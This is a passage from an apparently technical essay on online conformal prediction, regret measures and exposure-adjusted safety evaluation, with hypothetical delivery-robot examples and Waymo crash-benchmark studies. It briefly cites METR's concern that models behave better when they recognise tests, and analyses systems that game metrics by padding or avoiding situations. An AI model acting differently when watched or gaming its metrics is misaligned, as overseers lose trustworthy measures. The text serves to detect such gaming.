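The last term is the same for every learner, so regret compares learners on the total size of their thresholds, multiplied by α, plus the total distance by which scores exceeded those thresholds. With a 10% target, a unit of unnecessary size adds a tenth as much to this sum as a unit of shortfall.

### The blind schedule's regret

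The full-and-empty schedule meets its coverage target on any data, but Bhatnagar and colleagues show that regret can expose it. Suppose that every score is D/2, half the largest possible score. A fixed threshold of D/2 then has no loss at all. The schedule uses threshold D in a share 1 − α of the rounds, with a loss of αD/2 each time, and threshold 0 in the rest, with a loss of (1 − α)D/2. Its regret over T rounds is

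α(1 − α)DT,

which is 90 for α = 0.1, D = 1 and T = 1,000. For comparison, the paper has a regret guarantee for scale-free gradient descent, a relative of adaptive conformal inference whose steps shrink as the run goes on. If that method misses 100 times in the 1,000 rounds, its regret is at most about 26. In a run a hundred times as long, the guarantee grows to about 260 and the schedule's regret to 9,000.

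Regret is less effective at detecting the schedule on other data. Because the schedule ignores the scores, its average loss is always α(1 − α)D per round, so its regret depends only on how well the best fixed threshold does. The next table gives the approximate regret over 1,000 rounds for three kinds of data in random order, again with α = 0.1 and D = 1. The last column is for a learner that always uses the full set.

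| Scores | Loss per round of the best fixed threshold | Regret of the blind schedule | Regret of always using the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.045 | 45 | 5 |
| Nine in ten just above 0, the tenth equal to 1 | 0.09 | about 0 | about 0 |

In the last row, a fixed threshold just above 0 would cover 90% of outcomes with tiny sets. An efficiency measure would show the difference, but the pinball loss does not distinguish the three learners, because large shortfalls on the misses offset the benefit of the tiny sets.

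In the more ordinary case in the middle row, the learner that always uses the full set has a regret of only 5, well below the 26 that the guarantee allows a competent method. Its regret would exceed the guarantee only after about 27,000 rounds. With a 10% target, pinball regret therefore detects too much caution slowly and empty sets more quickly.

Regret also doesn't measure forecast quality, because every alternative uses the same model's scores. The road-distance model with intervals 18 metres long could have no regret if no fixed threshold would have done better with its poor estimates.

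### Low regret without coverage

A learner can also have very low regret and never cover the outcome. Ramalingam and colleagues give an example with a coverage target of 50%. The scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the learner's thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. Each threshold is 0.1 too low, so the learner's pinball loss is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 in every round. Any fixed threshold from 0.5 to 1 is equally good; 0.75, for example, is 0.25 away from every score and has a loss of 0.125 per round. (The paper gives these losses as 0.1 and 0.25, which leaves out the factor of 0.5 in its own definition.) The learner beats every fixed threshold by at least 0.075 per round on average, but its coverage is 0%.

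The example also works for a 90% target if the learner misses by less. With thresholds of 0.49 and 0.99, its loss is 0.009 per round, while the best fixed threshold, now 1, has a loss of 0.025. Coverage is still zero because a narrow miss counts as a full miss, even though it adds very little pinball loss.

The learner can have negative regret and no coverage because its thresholds rise and fall with the scores, which no fixed threshold can do. It cannot track the scores this way if they are independent draws from one distribution and it picks its threshold without seeing the input. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that no regret then leads to the target coverage, provided the scores are spread out smoothly enough. But the guarantee fails once the learner sees the input. Suppose half of the inputs are of a type that always scores 0.5 and the other half are of a type that always scores 1. A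 learner that uses a threshold of 0.4 for the first type and 0.9 for the second again has negative regret and no coverage.

### A comparison for each threshold

*Swap regret* removes this advantage. It is the total saving from replacing each threshold the learner used with the best fixed alternative for the rounds in which it used that threshold. In the example with a 50% target, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 saves 0.05 in every round, so the swap regret is 50 over 1,000 rounds.

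The matching requirement for coverage is *threshold-calibrated coverage*, where coverage is close to the target on the rounds of each threshold separately. When the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 90%, coverage at threshold s is s, and the best replacement for any threshold is 0.9. Switching from s to 0.9 reduces the loss by (s − 0.9)²/2 per round, so the reduction depends only on how far coverage is from the target. It is 0.005 per round for a threshold whose coverage is 10 points off and 0.405 for one whose coverage is 90 points off. The blind schedule has 900 rounds of the first kind and 100 of the second, which gives 4.5 + 40.5 = 45, the figure in the table.

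Ramalingam and colleagues prove the general version. If the scores at each threshold are smooth, low swap regret implies threshold-calibrated coverage and vice versa, up to a small error from the grid of permitted thresholds. Smooth means that no narrow range of scores holds too large a share of them and no wider range holds too small a share. If all scores were equal, the best threshold would cover either every outcome or none. If the scores left a wide gap, as in the last row of the table, the pinball loss would be flat across the gap, so the full set would have no swap regret despite its 100% coverage.

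Threshold-calibrated coverage rules out the blind schedule, which reaches 90% coverage only by averaging over its full and empty sets. The grid matters here too, because a learner that could choose a slightly different threshold every time would use each threshold for only one round, and one round cannot have 90% coverage.

### Gradient equilibrium

The loss bound gives neither kind of low regret, but it does give a property that *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) calls *gradient equilibrium*. A run is in gradient equilibrium if the average slope of the loss at the learner's choices approaches zero.

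For the pinball loss, the slope is α after a hit and −(1 − α) after a miss, so the average slope is α minus the miss rate. Gradient equilibrium is then the same thing as long-run coverage at the target. The identity behind the loss bound is also a special case. Whatever the loss function, gradient descent with a constant step satisfies

average slope over T rounds = (first choice − choice after round T)/(step × T),

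so it reaches gradient equilibrium exactly when its choices grow more slowly than T.

A learner can have slopes that average to zero without having low regret, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the loss is the distance from 0. A learner that alternates between 1 and −1 has slopes that average to zero, but it loses 1 in every round when it could have lost nothing. A learner that picks 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on has an average loss that shrinks to zero, but its average slope stays at 1.

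The gap also occurs with smooth losses. Suppose that temperatures alternate between 10 and 20 degrees, and that a forecaster's loss is the square of her error. The best fixed forecast is 15, with a loss of 25 a day. A forecaster who says 15 before every 10-degree day and 25 before every 20-degree day also loses 25 a day, so she has no regret, yet she is 5 degrees too high every time. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that forecasts like hers exist for any sequence. They also describe a property between no regret and gradient equilibrium, called *no move regret*, which means that no single shift applied to all of the learner's choices would have lowered its average loss in the long run. Gradient equilibrium guarantees no move regret for convex losses such as the pinball loss.

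The blind schedule has no move regret. If it widened every set by the same small amount, the penalty would rise by 0.1 per unit of widening on the nine rounds in ten with full sets and fall by 0.9 per unit on the tenth, where the set is empty, so the total would not change. Gradient equilibrium usefully describes what the loss bound guarantees and extends the bound to tasks such as removing bias from forecasts, but it does not rule out any degenerate behaviour that the bound allows.

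### Regret over every stretch of time

Another weakness of external regret is that when conditions change, a learner can have no regret despite doing poorly for much of the run. Bhatnagar and colleagues consider scores that are 1 in the first half of a run and 100 in the second. Over 1,000 rounds with a 10% target, the best fixed threshold is 100, so a learner that uses 100 throughout has no regret. But its threshold is 100 times larger than necessary for the first 500 rounds. It loses 0.1 × 99 in each of those rounds, or 4,950 in total, while a threshold of 1 would have lost nothing.

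*Strongly adaptive regret* for a length k is the largest external regret over any k consecutive rounds. The learner in the example has a strongly adaptive regret of 4,950 for k = 500. To keep this regret low for all lengths at once, the method of Bhatnagar and colleagues starts a new copy of a simple learner in every round. Most copies run briefly and a few run for a long time. The method averages their thresholds, giving more weight to copies that have done well, so a copy that started after a change can soon get most of the weight.

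The guarantee is weak for short runs. It limits strongly adaptive regret to at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)), but with a 10% target no learner can lose more than 0.9Dk over k rounds. When T = 1,000, the guarantee is the tighter limit only for stretches longer than about 2,200 rounds, which is more than the whole run. The evidence for short runs comes from tests on 4,227 daily series, with forecasts from the Prophet model and 120 test rounds each. The standard conformal method covered 59.9% of outcomes, and its worst stretch of 20 rounds was on average 61 points off the 90% target. The new method covered 86.7%, and its worst stretch was on average 17 points off. The two methods' typical intervals were equally wide.

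The improvement weakens the long-run bound. For the simple learner inside the method, the guaranteed coverage error shrinks like log T/T^(1/4), which is slower than the 1/T rate for adaptive conformal inference.

### Distance from the target in every round

Liang and colleagues (2026) define regret without a comparison threshold. In each round, the set has some probability of containing the outcome, given all past data and the learner's own random draws. *Training-conditional regret* adds up the distances between these probabilities and the target, then averages the total over possible histories. With a 90% target, the blind schedule is off by 18 points on average, as calculated earlier, so over 1,000 rounds its regret is 180. A learner that always uses the full set has a regret of 100 over the same period.

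These figures hold on all three kinds of data in the table, including the one on which pinball regret detected nothing. They also hold for the randomised schedule, even though its hits and misses look like an ideal forecaster's, because the measure treats the random draw as known. The long-run coverage error is never larger than this regret per round, so a low figure guarantees the coverage that the loss bound is about.

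The measure requires independent data, but the distribution may change over time. If it jumps N times over T rounds, the lowest regret that a method can guarantee grows like √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rounds and three jumps, this is 200, or an average of 0.02 per round, ignoring constants. If the distribution drifts gradually, the regret grows like √T + V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V measures the total drift.

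Liang and colleagues achieve both rates by dividing the rounds into blocks, each three times as long as the one before, and setting each block's threshold from the scores in the previous one. If the hit rate in some recent stretch strays too far from the target, the method starts again with short blocks. With the constants in their theorem, even an unbroken run of misses would have to last several thousand rounds to trigger a restart, so the theorem establishes growth rates but doesn't provide practical settings.

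A learner can do well on this measure too and still make poor forecasts. The forecaster from the previous section who always says "between 0 and 0.01" has a 90.1% chance of being right each day, as long as nobody knows what kind of day is coming. His training-conditional regret is almost zero, although he misses 99% of outcomes on the days when they are spread out.

### Regret on rounds that the learner chose

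All these measures take the rounds as given. For the delivery robot, external regret could compare its useful output with that of the best fixed driving policy that would have met the 5% target on the same rounds. The robot that pads its record with 5,385 empty laps delivers all 10,000 parcels fast. Its incident rate is 4.8% with the laps included, and no policy could have delivered more on those rounds, so its regret is zero.

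The steering robot, which empties the square with 200 incidents and then drives fast on quiet streets, has a regret of at most 200 deliveries, the number it failed to make. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the run, so the robot has no regret in the technical sense. The robot that always drives fast while its customers leave by themselves has a regret of exactly zero, because its incident rate over the ten weeks is 3.3% and every request it receives gets the maximum output.

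A penalty for incidents would help with padding. If each incident cancels three units of output, a fast trip through the square is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average and a slow one 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The padding robot then has a regret of at least 0.2 × 2,000 = 400, and extra laps can reduce the average per round but not the total. The penalty does little against steering, because once the customers beyond the square have gone, there are no more trips there to add regret.

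### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that external regret compares the learner with an alternative as if the environment would have reacted in the same way to both. A learner can therefore lower its regret by increasing the alternatives' losses. In their example, the environment answers one action with the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the learner does then. A learner that repeats this action forever has almost no regret, because every alternative loses just as much.

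Their remedy is *policy regret*. If fₜ gives the loss in round t as a function of all actions up to that round, then

policy regret = expected total of fₜ(learner's actions 1 to t) − lowest total of fₜ(y, y, …, y) over all actions y.

The alternative now has to live with the consequences of its own past. For the robot that always drives fast, the two kinds of regret disagree about the careful policy, which is fast on quiet streets and slow in the square:

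| Over ten weeks | Always fast | Careful, on the requests that the fast robot received | Careful, on the requests that it would have received itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from beyond the square | 648 | 648 | 1,303 |
| All requests | 8,297 | 8,297 | 8,952 |
| Useful output | 8,297 | 8,038 | 8,431 |

On the requests the fast robot received, the careful policy looks 259 units worse than the fast one. If it had been used instead, it would have produced 134 units more, because it would have kept more customers.

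Policy regret reveals steering only if the steering lowers the learner's total. If nobody replaces the lost customers, the robot that empties the square delivers 8,000 parcels, compared with 9,200 for the careful policy, so its policy regret is at least 1,200. But if new requests from quiet streets replace the lost ones, it delivers 9,800 parcels and beats the careful policy, even after allowing for how everybody reacted. The total does not include the loss to the people beyond the square, who no longer get their deliveries.

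*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that low external regret and low policy regret can be incompatible. This happens in an environment like the one Krueger and colleagues modelled on the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a patient move earns a reward of 3 and a greedy move 5 if the previous move was patient, but 0 and 1 if the previous move was greedy. The greedy move earns more in every round, so a learner with low external regret must be greedy nearly always, and it earns about 1 per round. A learner that is always patient earns 3 per round and has no policy regret, but its external regret grows by 2 each round.

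### When a learner can keep policy regret low

No learner can keep its policy regret low in every environment. The proof by Arora and colleagues in the 2012 paper uses an environment that reacts only to the first action. Suppose the learner takes action y first with probability p. The first round has no loss, and every later round has a loss of 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is then p(T − 1), while always taking any other action would have led to no loss. With two actions, the learner must take one of them first with a probability of at least one half, so in some such environment its policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Its external regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round. A city that bans the robot forever after one wrong first trip would be an environment like this, and the robot cannot find out in advance which trip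 is wrong.

A positive result requires the environment to forget. Suppose the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The learner can then take the same action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and treat the average loss of the batch as the result of a single decision. If its ordinary regret over J decisions is at most R(J), its policy regret is at most

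τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term arises because each decision now counts for τ rounds. The second covers the first m rounds of each batch, when the environment is still reacting to the previous action, and the third covers rounds left over at the end. When R grows like the square root of the number of decisions, as it does for a learner that has few options and sees only its own losses, batches of about T^(1/3) rounds give a policy regret of order T^(2/3). Dekel and others showed in 2014 that no method can improve on this rate when the learner sees only its own losses.

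The rate does not show how regret depends on the memory length m. In an earlier example, customers came back after L quiet requests, and steering was worthwhile only if L was at least 4,750. With m = 4,750, batches of T^(1/3) rounds are longer than m only if T exceeds 107 billion. An operator who knows m can use longer batches. For a million requests and batches of about 45,000, the formula gives a policy regret of at most about 360,000, if R(J) is √J. This is better than no guarantee, but it still allows a loss in more than a third of all rounds. If customers never come back, m is unlimited and the result does not apply.

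Other positive results replace forgetting with a different assumption:

- **A slow opponent.** The 2018 paper covers games between two learners. If both use no-regret algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that a change in the last few rounds barely alters their choices, each also has low policy regret. Common algorithms meet this condition. A customer who leaves for good after one incident does not.
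- **A manageable number of states.** Work on reinforcement learning compares the learner with every rule that assigns an action to each state, and lets each rule visit the states it would lead to. These bounds get worse as the number of states grows. An environment that remembers the last 20 choices between two actions already has over a million states.
- **Recovery from mistakes.** Ryabko and Hutter showed in 2008 that a learner can eventually do well in environments where it can recover quickly from any mistake. Their algorithm is not practical to run.
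- **Gradual wear.** Heidari and others (2016) let the loss of each option change as the learner keeps using it, but only along curves of a few regular shapes.

The comparison class must also stay small. *Complete* policy regret compares the learner with every possible sequence of actions. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) explains that keeping this regret low can be as hard as guessing a hidden bit in each round with few mistakes, even when the learner's actions don't affect the environment. It adds that in some games low complete policy regret is unattainable even if the environment has a short memory and meets a further restriction.

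### Estimating it

An operator can compute external regret from her records if she knows the loss each alternative would have had in each round. Policy regret also depends on requests that nobody made, so she needs some way to generate them.

She can try each policy long enough to see its effects. De Farias and Megiddo (2006) rely on this and assume that a learner can, at any point, find an action's true value by repeating it often enough. This assumption fails if the first policy has driven customers away for good, because the second policy then starts in an empty square. Running each policy in a different but similar city from the start avoids the problem, but it exposes one of the cities to the reckless robot.

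Otherwise she needs a model of how people react. Her records show how many customers order again after an incident, and the result of the ten-week example depends heavily on that number. If everybody leaves after an incident, the careful policy is ahead by 134 units after ten weeks. If only half of them leave, the reckless robot is ahead by 108. The length of the comparison also matters. Even if everybody leaves, the reckless robot is 26 units ahead after six weeks, and the careful policy overtakes it only in the seventh.

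## Coverage of situations: where the losses fall and what was never met

A robot that empties the square can score better on policy regret, because one total for the whole city doesn't show who lost their deliveries. An operator can sort the rounds into types of situation, then check whether the loss is acceptable within each type and whether each type came up as often as it should have. The second check matters because a system can have a perfect record in situations it has learned to avoid.

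### A target for each group

A *group* is a set of rounds, and the operator can tell whether a round belongs to it before she sees the outcome. Groups may overlap, so a trip through the square on a rainy night can belong to three of them. *Group-conditional coverage* requires the target coverage within each group. *Multivalid coverage* also divides each group by the threshold that the system used and requires the target coverage in each part, which rules out the blind schedule of full and empty sets.

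*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that achieves this on sequences picked by an adversary, provided the scores don't pile up on a single value. The user lists the groups, and the method divides the possible thresholds into bands. For each combination of group and band, it records whether coverage has been too high or too low, so 20 groups and 10 bands require 200 records. In each round it combines the records of the groups to which the input belongs. If these show too much coverage in one band and too little in a neighbouring band, it picks at random between two thresholds on either side of their border. The two thresholds are almost equal, so the choice hardly changes the prediction set, but it determines which band's records are updated. Foster's forecaster chose between neighbouring probabilities in much the same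 way.

In a cell with n rounds, the permitted error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and no method can do better in general. With a 90% target, even an ideal forecaster's coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points over 100 rounds and 10 percentage points over nine rounds.

Bastani and colleagues compared their method with adaptive conformal inference on 20 years of stock returns. They put the trading days into overlapping groups (every second day, every third day and so on) and added a different amount of noise to each group. Only their method reached the target in every group. When they sorted the days by score, from easiest to hardest, adaptive conformal inference gave the full interval on most days, much like the blind schedule, while the new method's intervals widened as the scores rose.

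### One weight per group

Ramalingam and colleagues extend adaptive conformal inference to groups in a simpler way. Each group i has a weight θᵢ, which starts at zero, and the threshold in a round is the sum of the weights of the groups to which that round belongs. After a miss, each of those weights rises by η(1 − α). After a hit, each falls by ηα. The other weights stay the same. Adding up the updates gives

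θᵢ = η × (misses in group i − α × rounds in group i),

so each weight is a running total for its own group, as λ is for the whole run. Dividing by the number of rounds gives the paper's bound:

coverage error in group i ≤ ‖θ‖/(η × rounds in group i),

where ‖θ‖ is the size of the largest weight.

If the groups don't overlap, each weight is a separate controller. With scores between 0 and 1, a 90% target and η = 0.05, no group can have more than about 21 misses too many, the same allowance as for a whole run. Overlapping groups are harder to control, because a large positive weight on one group can offset a large negative weight on another. For these, Ramalingam and colleagues can only prove that the weights grow no faster than √T. The next table shows both limits on the coverage error. The last column is for three overlapping groups, a step of 1 and a run of 10,000 rounds:

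| Rounds in the group | Separate groups, η = 0.05 | Three overlapping groups, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 point | 10 points |
| 200 | 10 points | no limit |
| 20 | no limit | no limit |
| 0 | undefined | undefined |

"No limit" means that the formula gives more than 90 points, the largest error possible.

The method did much better in practice than the last column suggests. In tests on stock volatility, aerofoil noise and the incomes of 52,794 people, the weights stayed below a small constant. Coverage reached its target faster than with the method of Bastani and colleagues, which did not fully converge for some of the smaller groups. Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture that the √T limit is far too pessimistic when each round is either in a group or out of it, but a smaller numerator would still not help a group that has no rounds.

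### The square gets its own controller

Padding stops working once the operator tracks the square separately. The robot that drives fast everywhere and adds 5,385 empty laps has an overall incident rate of 4.8%, but its rate in the square is still 30%. If she gives the square its own λ, with a target of 5% and the earlier settings, the bound caps incidents there at 0.05 × 2,000 + 21 = 121 over 2,000 requests, down from the robot's current 600. Laps elsewhere don't change this cap.

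However, the robot can meet that cap by refusing requests. Slow driving has an incident rate of 10% in the square, so the robot could drive slowly on about 60% of requests there and refuse the rest, or refuse them all and have no incidents. If refusals don't count as rounds, refusing them all leaves no incident rate to measure.

The robot's record can look even better if customers stop making the requests it refuses. Suppose it refuses its first 150 requests through the square, and people there stop asking. Over 10,000 requests in total, the square then has 150 rounds and no incidents, which meets any loss target. A guarantee within groups limits losses only in situations that arise, so it can't show that a system is keeping situations from arising.

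### Losses bunched in time

Losses can also gather in one part of the run. *Windowed coverage* is the coverage over each stretch of k consecutive rounds, and the operator reports the lowest value. A schedule that outputs 900 full sets and then 100 empty ones has 90% coverage overall and 0% in its worst window of 100.

The conformal controller limits windows as well, as long as λ has a cap. Over any stretch of k rounds, λ changes by at most η × (εk − losses in the stretch), and for the delivery robot it can fall by no more than 1.05, from its cap of 1 to its floor of −0.05. Dividing by η = 0.05 gives

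losses in any k consecutive rounds ≤ εk + 21.

This allows 26 incidents in 100 requests and 71 in 1,000, so the limit is loose for short windows.

A tight long-run bound can make coverage in individual windows worse, because the swings in single rounds that Gui and colleagues describe also affect coverage over a window. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the step is 0.05, each hit lowers the coverage of the next set by 0.5 percentage points and each miss raises it by 4.5 percentage points.

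A window can also have low coverage by chance. An ideal forecaster with a 90% target has about a 1.1% chance of missing six or more times in 20 rounds. Over 50 separate windows of 20 rounds, the chance that at least one has coverage of 70% or lower is 43%. The operator therefore has to compare the worst window with what chance would produce. Windows also fail to reveal slow damage. The robot that spreads its 200 incidents in the square over 4,500 requests has a rate of about 5.4% in a typical window.

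### Comparing the mix with a reference

To find out whether situations came up as often as they should have, the operator needs a *reference mix*, which is the share of rounds that each type would have if the system didn't influence it. For the robot, this could be the share of orders in the month before the service began, with 20% through the square and 80% on quiet streets. An *exposure report* sets the actual shares beside these. She can also reweight the losses to the reference mix:

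reweighted loss = sum over all types of (reference share × loss rate within the type).

| Policy | Share of trips through the square | Incident rate | Rate in the square | Rate reweighted to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 2.8% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Fast everywhere, with 5,385 laps | 13% | 4.8% | 30% | 6.8% |
| Fast everywhere for ten weeks, while customers leave | 8% | 3.3% | 30% | 6.8% |
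| Empty the square with 200 incidents, then fast | 2% | 3.0% | 100% | 20.8% |
| Refuse every request through the square | 0% | 1.0% | no trips | undefined |

With padding, the rate returns to 6.8%, where it was before the laps. Newspaper deliveries on quiet streets would give the same result as the empty laps, although they did not show up in either efficiency or regret. The ten-week robot's rate also returns to its old value, because its trips through the square were as dangerous at the end as at the beginning.

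The fourth row needs more care because reweighting assumes that past trips of a type predict future ones, and 200 deliberately reckless trips may not. Having few trips also makes the result noisy. If the rate in the square is 30% but the robot has made only 20 trips there, the standard error is 10 points for the estimate of that rate and 2 points for the reweighted rate.

Reweighting cannot help in the last row. The operator needs the *refusal rate by type*, which is 100% in the square and 0% elsewhere. A robot that refused half of all requests at random would have a rate of 50% in both. But refusal rates are only informative while people keep asking. After they give up, the only sign of a change is that the square's share of requests has fallen from 20% to almost nothing.

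### Visit counts and tests from outside

The operator can also require a minimum number of visits to each type before she accepts any claim about it. If the true incident rate were 5%, a robot would have a 4.8% chance of making 59 trips without an incident. She therefore needs at least 59 incident-free trips to claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the rate is below 5%. If an incident occurs during those trips, she needs more.

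A minimum number of visits still lets the system pick the easiest ones. With *injected tests*, someone other than the learner decides when each type of situation arises, for instance by placing 200 orders from addresses beyond the square at random times. If the robot refuses them, the refusals are recorded. If it drives fast, it causes about 60 incidents, give or take 6 or 7, compared with about 20 if it drives slowly. The test orders continue even if every customer in the square is frightened away, so they still measure how the robot drives there.

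The operator should report the test orders separately, because adding them to the average changes the mix again, and easy tests would lower the average loss. The test orders should also look like ordinary ones, because a robot that can recognise them could drive carefully only on those trips. METR raised this concern about models that behave better when tested. But ordinary-looking tests endanger real pedestrians. A closed course with dummies avoids that danger, but the robot can recognise it much more easily.

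### Driverless cars and human drivers

Safety comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers already adjust for exposure. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and comparing their crash rate with an average driver's would be misleading if the taxis drove on different streets at different hours.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided the areas around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell, they divided the number of crashes that police reported in 2022 by the distance that people drove there. They then averaged these human rates, weighting each cell by the distance that Waymo's cars drove in it:

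adjusted benchmark = sum over cells of (Waymo miles × human crash rate)/total Waymo miles.

The Waymo miles came from 21.9 million miles without a human at the wheel. For San Francisco, they made a separate adjustment for the time of day. The table gives the factor by which each adjustment multiplies the human crash rate:

| Crashes with | San Francisco, place | Phoenix, place | Los Angeles, place | San Francisco, time of day |
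|---|---|---|---|---|
| a police report | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| an airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| a serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| a death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Fatal crashes were too rare for the last row to mean much. In the other rows, most factors are well above 1, because the taxis spent more time than other cars in the busy districts where people crash more often.

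The adjustment can also make the comparison harder for the company. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with few crashes, and the adjustment factor was then below 1. Without the adjustment, the cars would at first have looked better than they were, then worse once they reached the north-east of the city.

A later study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, adjusted for place and time together. It used hourly traffic data for four counties and 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. People who drove where and when the taxis did would have crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times the average, depending on how serious the crashes are. Compared with this benchmark, the taxis had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 86% fewer with airbag deployments and 90% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Without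 the adjustment, they would still have had roughly 69% to 75% fewer crashes with injuries.

Both place and time raise the benchmark, since the taxis drive a larger share of their miles in densely populated areas and late at night than people do. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people drive 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., and the taxis drive about four times that share. Human crash rates in those hours were two to six times the average. Rates also differ between cities. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, so a national average would be wrong for both cities by a factor of about three.

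These studies adjust the benchmark to match the system's mix of situations, whereas the robot's reweighted rate adjusts the system's losses to match a reference mix. Both methods expose padding. On the padded robot's own mix, with 13% of trips through the square, the careful policy would have an incident rate of about 2.2%, less than half the padded robot's 4.8%. But a matched benchmark can't reveal avoidance, because if the robot never enters the square, the benchmark leaves out the square too, and the robot's 1% rate on quiet streets equals the careful policy's.

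### Who chooses the groups and the reference

The choice of human benchmark can decide the result, because a higher human crash rate makes robotaxis look safer. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the benchmark that Cruise, another robotaxi company, used for its first million miles. According to the paper, the benchmark study put the human rate at one crash per 15,414 miles, but it was unclear how the study had located crashes within San Francisco. The study had a "high confidence" rate for a small part of the city but chose a higher rate for the city as a whole.

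Exposure data usually come from the company itself. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the American order requiring operators to report crashes doesn't require them to report mileage. They know of no company except Waymo, their employer, that has published its mileage by area. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance prices, had to estimate exposure by interpolating between mileage totals Waymo had announced.

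Scanlon and colleagues recommend that developers publish their benchmarks before driving many miles, justify their reporting period, and give independent researchers access to the data. They warn that more data also create more opportunities for cherry-picking, because someone who tries enough groupings will find one that looks good.

Small groups are easy to leave out. Bastani and colleagues dropped four of the nine race categories from their census test because they contained so few people, and Ramalingam and colleagues put them back. A coarse group can hide differences as much as an overall average does. Suppose a quarter of the trips through the square happen on market days and have an incident rate of 75%, while the rest have a rate of 15%. The group's rate is then 30%. Finer groups show the difference, but each has fewer rounds. Chen and colleagues chose fairly large cells because the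 crash locations and traffic counts were too imprecise for smaller ones.

### Groups that the learner can redefine

The learner should have no influence over which group a round belongs to. Suppose the robot makes its 5,385 empty laps through the square at dawn, when nobody is there and the incident rate is 1%. The square's incident rate is now 8.9% over 7,385 trips. These are 48% of all trips, so the exposure report shows no shortage. The reweighted rate is 0.2 × 8.9% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.6%, which is lower than the careful policy's 2.8%, although every customer's delivery is as dangerous as before. Splitting the square's trips by hour or counting only customers' orders would reveal the problem.

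The robot's choice of route causes a similar problem. If a request counts as hard only when the robot enters the square, the robot can turn hard rounds into easy ones by taking a long detour. Classifying requests by the customer's address avoids this, because each request stays in its group whichever way the robot goes. A safe detour is then correctly counted as lowering the incident rate for those customers.

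Crash types can't serve as groups, because nobody knows the type of a crash before it happens. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars. A type's share of crashes falls if its rate falls proportionally more than the total crash rate, so we can't tell from the mix alone how often either kind of car crashes.

### Situations nobody listed

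A reference mix contains only the situations that somebody thought of and counted. Police records list the weather at the time of a crash, but there are no figures for how far people drive in severe weather, so Chen and colleagues could not adjust for it. They also left out the 0.01% of Waymo's miles that were driven in cells without traffic counts. Leaving out those miles hardly affects their result, but in another system the rounds that fit no category could be the dangerous ones.

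An operator can add a category for rounds that fit no other category and watch its size. If the robot starts to meet flooded streets or parades, the category grows, and she can check whether those rounds need a category of their own. This works only for situations the robot meets. If it has never gone near the harbour, the harbour won't appear in any category until somebody outside the system asks why there are no deliveries there.

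### When avoiding a situation is right

Some avoidance is sensible. Waymo's cars don't operate in fog, rain or blowing sand beyond certain limits, and the company started in quieter districts before expanding. An exposure report can show that a system avoids a situation, but whether it should is a separate decision.

A strict target within each group can even force avoidance. In the square, slow driving causes incidents on 10% of trips, so a robot that has to stay at 5% there must refuse about half of the requests. If the operator wants every request served, she has to accept a higher rate in the square or find a safer way to deliver there.

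The answer depends on what happens to the refused requests. Suppose human couriers take all 2,000 of them. If the couriers have incidents on 2% of their trips, refusing reduces incidents in the square from 200 to 40. If their rate is 12%, incidents rise to 240, and people in the square are worse off even though the robot has a spotless record. The operator can find this out only by tracking the requests the robot declined, as researchers had to follow heart patients who never had surgery.

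Waymo's figures show how much safety benefit a fleet could lose by avoiding some situations. Waymo estimates that its taxis were in 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been at the same places and times. Of those crashes, 189 would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. A fleet that didn't drive during those hours might well have had a lower crash rate per mile, but it would have prevented fewer than half as many injury crashes.
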